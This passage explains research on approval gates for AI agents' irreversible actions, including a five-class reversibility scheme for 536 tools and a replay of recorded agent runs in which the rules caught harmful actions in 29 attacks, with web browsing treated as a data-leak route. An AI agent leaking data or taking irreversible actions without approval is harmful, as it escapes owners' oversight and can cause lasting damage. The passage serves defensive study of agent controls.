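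For a sequence of tool calls, *POLAR* (2026) produces a hard yes-or-no gate and a separate running total of partial losses. The maintenance agent's owner could similarly require permission for every irreversible action and keep the budget of 100 for ordinary wear.

Sorting actions also takes judgment. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes, from actions that only read data to those that nobody can take back, such as sending content to outsiders, and applies them to 536 tools. Tool providers' own hints led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the reviewed labels matched the original draft, and most of the others were stricter.

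They also replayed recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have required approval. The rules caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every change. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data. In ordinary runs, the rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, nearly the same as the simpler rule. At that rate, an agent that did one run a day for 1,000 days would need approval nearly 1,600 times.

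Waghmare and Sufi don't regard reversibility as a substitute for limits on severity, because a harm can be serious even if someone later compensates for it. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit along with everything a colleague had written since.
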